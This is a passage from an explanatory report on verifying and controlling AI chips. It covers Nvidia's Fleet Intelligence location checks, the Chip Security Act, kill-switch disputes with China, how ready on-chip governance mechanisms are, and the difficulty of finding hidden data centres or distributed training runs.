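Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as a free, optional service for data-centre operators. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says it shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' health, and verifies the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. Nvidia also offers it as an open-source project. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool assesses location from server data and communication delays.

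On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have brought into China in two years. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused.

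Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the location of their own products for BIS audits. This works well for an honest neocloud that wants to show its chips are where they should be. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. Catching a smuggler posing as a customer is harder, because the smuggler would be running the software. Voltgrid News reports that the tool can attest only Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

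### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As of 9 December 2026 it was not yet law, but the House's final version of the annual defence bill included it, along with two other export-control bills. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

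Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unintentionally helped the Act progress. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification, as far as is practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site count. The Commerce Department chooses among these options, so it could satisfy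 the law with on-site inventories alone and never require a chip to send a signal.

The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill had:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
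| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If negotiators kept these deadlines in the defence bill and the Act became law in December 2026, exporters would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, while stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. In the year before the basic deadline, Nvidia would ship about 860,000 Rubin GPUs at the current rate, though many would stay in the United States. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already in a Chinese data centre could stay there unchecked.

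### Too much or too little

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives assured him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. He remembers their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

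Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is workable. But the account fits Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence. The association has a point about "untested", since Avellar and Grunewald also class delay-based checks as novel, and no government has yet relied on them against determined smugglers. Its claim that the bill is "infeasible" is much harder to defend, because the bill accepts a site audit.

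Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. "Periodic" inspections could follow a timetable, which would let owners move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by also visiting at short notice. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines, and to a clause that allows but doesn't require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Such a record could later help to verify a treaty.

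The deadlines are upper limits, and the department could choose to act sooner and order unannounced inspections. The missing record is the more serious weakness, because without one a location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia but not that it should have been in Japan.

### China, the H20 and kill switches

It is easy to portray a chip as a spying device if it can help an American agency locate it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of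 a backdoor in the H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case on 5 August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a control hardwired into a chip is a permanent weakness, because hackers or hostile states that find it can use it too. The post's main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let it decrypt users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, buyers distrusted it, and the government abandoned it.

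The Clipper chip also failed to stop its owners from blocking government access. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that they could forge the data field that provided this access and still use the encryption. A smuggler with a stolen key would defeat a location check in much the same way.

Reber rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or erase remotely, because those are optional software features under the user's control, whereas nobody can remove a switch built into the hardware. By that distinction, location-checking software is not a backdoor if its code is published and the operator chooses to install it, can see every message it sends and can delete it. Fleet Intelligence met those conditions when it was optional. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use it, so they can still read the code but can no longer freely decline to run it.

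Supporters of flexHEG can similarly reply that its design would be public and no single government could change its rules, unlike a control hidden by Nvidia or an American agency. But experts still can't fully confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Openness also addresses only Reber's objection to secret controls, not the objection to compulsory ones, because owners can't be in charge of a mechanism meant to restrain them.

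According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (August 2025), American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted, though not in the chips themselves. A foreign buyer who has read this has less reason to believe assurances about the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the Chip Security Act's measures would preserve the world's trust in American technology. When Congress moved to add the three export-control bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The package also bans sales of the best chips to China, so Beijing's complaint is about much more than tracking.

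### Location, usage and remote shutdown

Much of the dispute treats tracking and kill switches as one thing, but they give outsiders very different powers over an owner:

| Function | What the other party gains | What a mistake or misuse could cost an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity, its rough position and whether it is switched on | An unnecessary inspection, or exposure of a secret site |
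| Usage data | When and how hard the chips work, and perhaps on what | Disclosure of research or business plans |
| Remote shutdown | The power to stop the work | Loss of the data centre until someone restores it |

A location check needs only one short message now and then. The owner's firewall can log that message and block everything else, and the chip keeps working whatever the result. The chip's location may still be sensitive, for instance if an army uses the chips.

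A service that collected performance counters to monitor the machines' health could also show its operator which customers were training models, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could identify training from those counters alone. If a law requires only proof of location, a tool that sends nothing else will be easier for foreign buyers to accept.

A location check can become a means of remote shutdown, though the two are different powers. In *5G CATS*, a chip that keeps failing its region check stops working when its lease runs out. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Such a law would bring the United States close to the licensing schemes that Petrie designed, and Nvidia could hardly keep telling Chinese customers that its chips have no kill switch.

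Even without such a law, Nvidia's denial applies only to the chips as they are now. Petrie's design for offline licences suggests that a firmware update could add an off-switch to an H100, and Nvidia signs the firmware. An owner can refuse the update, but that may be difficult for a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for support and future chips.

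## How ready the mechanisms are and what they leave uncovered

Petrie estimates that engineers could demonstrate a firmware off-switch for existing chips within months. Most other controls on what a chip does are years away, and even a perfect control would govern only the chips that have it.

### Ratings for 20 mechanisms

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on the nine-level technology readiness scale after reviewing the literature on compute governance and hardware security.

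| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | 2–3 | FLOP counters on the chip, flexHEG, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

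Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is further along than a secure one. Coarse power monitoring works now, for instance, but using it to identify AI training takes more engineering.

Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit a domestic regulator, a pair of rival states, a treaty with many members, or an industry that regulates itself. Domestic regulators can mostly rely on mechanisms that already exist. For a treaty, four of the six core mechanisms Ansari selects still need research: FLOP counters, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. This is true of features inside the chip, but the other two core mechanisms are inspections, which are possible now, and controls on chipmaking equipment, some of which are already in force.

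Ansari rated the mechanisms alone, without a panel of experts, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but Nvidia now supports it across groups of up to 72 GPUs.

### More hopeful and more practical assessments

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse secret data without revealing it. This fits Ansari's ratings, because a single-purpose device is easier to build than a processor that can enforce any rule.

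In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the approaches they discussed were not ready to deploy at scale. Proving which version of a model is running seemed achievable with current methods, and AI companies have their own reasons to want such proof, such as detecting tampering by insiders. Proving how much computing power was used in training was still a topic for future research.

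Amodo's *Verification SitRep* reports on the status of checking workloads by re-running them. Lucid Computing summarises it as finding significant progress on the algorithms but almost none on the work needed to deploy them. Amodo grades several tasks as not on track, including securing the servers that re-run the work, making sure network taps are properly installed, and physical security. Attempts to break a re-running system had not started. Lucid has an interest in emphasising these gaps because its testbed is meant to fill some of them, but the published experiments, mostly on a few GPUs, show the same pattern.

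Avellar and Grunewald looked only for methods that could work within about a year. Of their ten methods, only two concern what chips are used for, and both rely on records. An exporter can compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, or an auditor can check how much computing a cloud company has provided to each customer. They rate the first method's effectiveness as low and the second's as medium.

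### How long new chips would take

Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would then take another four years to spread widely enough. The table compares this with the later estimate by Petrie and Aarne. Their figure for how long older chips stay useful in frontier development is based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI.

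| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total | Finished if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | August 2030 to late 2034 |

The similar upper limits are weak confirmation, because Aarne worked on both estimates. Petrie and Aarne's lower limit is earlier mainly because they expect new chips to displace old ones faster, which depends on total computing power continuing to grow. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every chip sold after the change had the new feature, older chips would provide about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, their share would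 take about five and a half years to fall to a tenth.

Petrie and Aarne chose their 2027 target to be ready for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Developers may still be using those buildings and chips well after 2030. If Nvidia began in December 2026 and needed only a year, the first modified chips would appear at the end of 2027. But Petrie and Aarne mention reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take three years. The first chips would then arrive at the end of 2029, and older ones would remain useful until 2032 or 2033. The estimate also counts only from when the manufacturer begins active work, and Nvidia has publicly argued against building such controls into its chips.

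Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the new parts or firmware are easy to integrate, so a project starting now could finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. They call ease of integration their main uncertainty.

Ansari worries that governments will lose the opportunity to require new features before those features are ready. Governments can impose them on nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. These dates are very uncertain, but a project that took the full 7.9 years would miss the earlier one.

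### The research programme and its funding

Petrie and Aarne propose a programme costing $10 million to $100 million that would not depend on a chip manufacturer. It has four projects:

| Project | Intended result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | A tamper-evident design for existing data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing NICs and an open-source processor design | 12–44 |
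| Compute graph | A language for describing workloads and methods to check each operation | About 24 |
| Automated checks | Programs that decide from the logs whether a job followed the rules | 4–14 or more |

The total is about 42 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. At 42 person-years, $10 million would provide about $240,000 per person-year, which leaves little for manufacturing test chips.

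Petrie and Aarne expect the compute graph to be the most important breakthrough. Relying on it is also risky, because the automated checks depend on an accurate graph, which in turn depends on a trustworthy processor. If the graph fails, they suggest keeping the processor and enclosure and replacing the graph with a workload classifier.

There is no public sign that anyone has funded the whole programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risks, held a grant round for flexHEG in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists one grant of $22,000 from that round. ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG report, has since put nearly £50 million into Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *scaling trust call for proposals* (2026) offers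 £100,000 to £3 million per team and includes research on ways for agents to establish trust through physical devices. Some of that research could be useful for guarantee processors, but the money isn't for building one.

Smaller sources of support opened in 2026. FAR.AI lists quick research grants, an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress. A report from another workshop, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". It found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, which is a serious gap because Chinese experts would have to inspect and trust the technology.

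### Chips already sold and hidden data centres

A feature added to next year's accelerators would not cover the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, enough for more than 1,200 clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3. Inspectors could monitor many of these chips from outside, for example with network taps, but only after locating them.

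Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked just for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

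They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored data centres, ensuring that every new chip goes into a monitored data centre, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. The table shows how a data centre's visible signs diminish as it gets smaller. The last column assumes that H100s run at their peak rate for 8-bit numbers.

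| H100s or equivalent | Power | Visible from outside | Operations in about two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10²⁴ |

The 10-megawatt dividing line comes largely from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in the sample above that size and missed every one below it, but only four were below it. The test also didn't involve anyone trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. But they think that if a state tries to hide facilities, nobody can rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the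 upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Some proposed agreements would require inspectors to find much smaller sites. The strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor groups of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a number that could fit in two servers.

Proposals for retrofit systems generally do not address the problem of secret data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way to verify existing data centres. In the discussion below it, a reader objects that a government could build one the verifier doesn't know about. The reply accepts this as "a very important, upstream problem" with solutions that are more political than technical.

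Tracking every new chip from the factory would at least stop the stock of hidden chips from growing. If a million hidden chips make up about 5 per cent of the world's computing power today, they would make up only 0.2 per cent after four years of growth at the recent rate. Their share would fall more slowly if an agreement slowed the production of new chips.

### Smaller runs in more places

A developer can also divide a training run among sites that each look harmless. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training one of them, INTELLECT-1, required synchronising the sites only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep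 up with the largest centralised runs.

Distributed training is a bigger problem for satellite searches and traffic limits than for flexHEG's operation log. The log is passed along with the results, so its count of operations would stay correct across any number of sites if every chip had a guarantee processor. The system would have to treat results from unmonitored chips as outside data.

Small hidden sites become more dangerous as training takes less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take between about 4 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time new chips had replaced old ones. A hidden site with 100 to 1,000 H100s could then train it within a few months, and lowering the FLOP limit would not help find the site.

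Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and that a finished model can perform better if it uses more compute for each answer. A guarantee processor could record that extra computation, but a rule that applied only to training would not cover it.

### Chips made outside the agreement

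An on-chip guarantee also depends on every important manufacturer including it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is manageable today because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make HBM, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now. If dangerous models eventually need only simpler chips, a secret factory would become easier to build, though it would still be larger and more visible than the data centres it supplied.

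A country outside the agreement wouldn't need to keep its factory secret. Huawei already designs accelerators, and China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking. Ansari found assessments of China's progress ranging from "generations behind" in key equipment to domestic chips approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development. If Chinese companies could meet their own needs, a guarantee built only into Nvidia's chips would bind other countries but not China, the country most American proposals target.

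### Why partial coverage can still help

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion harder. A state that trained in secret on 10,000 H100s would need about two months for a run that 1,000 Vera Rubin racks could finish in about eleven hours. That delay is a large handicap in a race, but it is less reassuring if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from ever building a particular kind of model, because a slow violation would still succeed.

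Amodo recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. A cheat would evade all three only one time in eight. But if all three operate inside declared data centres, a run in a hidden one evades them every time. At least one check therefore has to cover undeclared chips, for example through electricity records, satellite images or protection for whistleblowers. These methods work best against large sites, since small ones use less power and employ fewer people who might talk.
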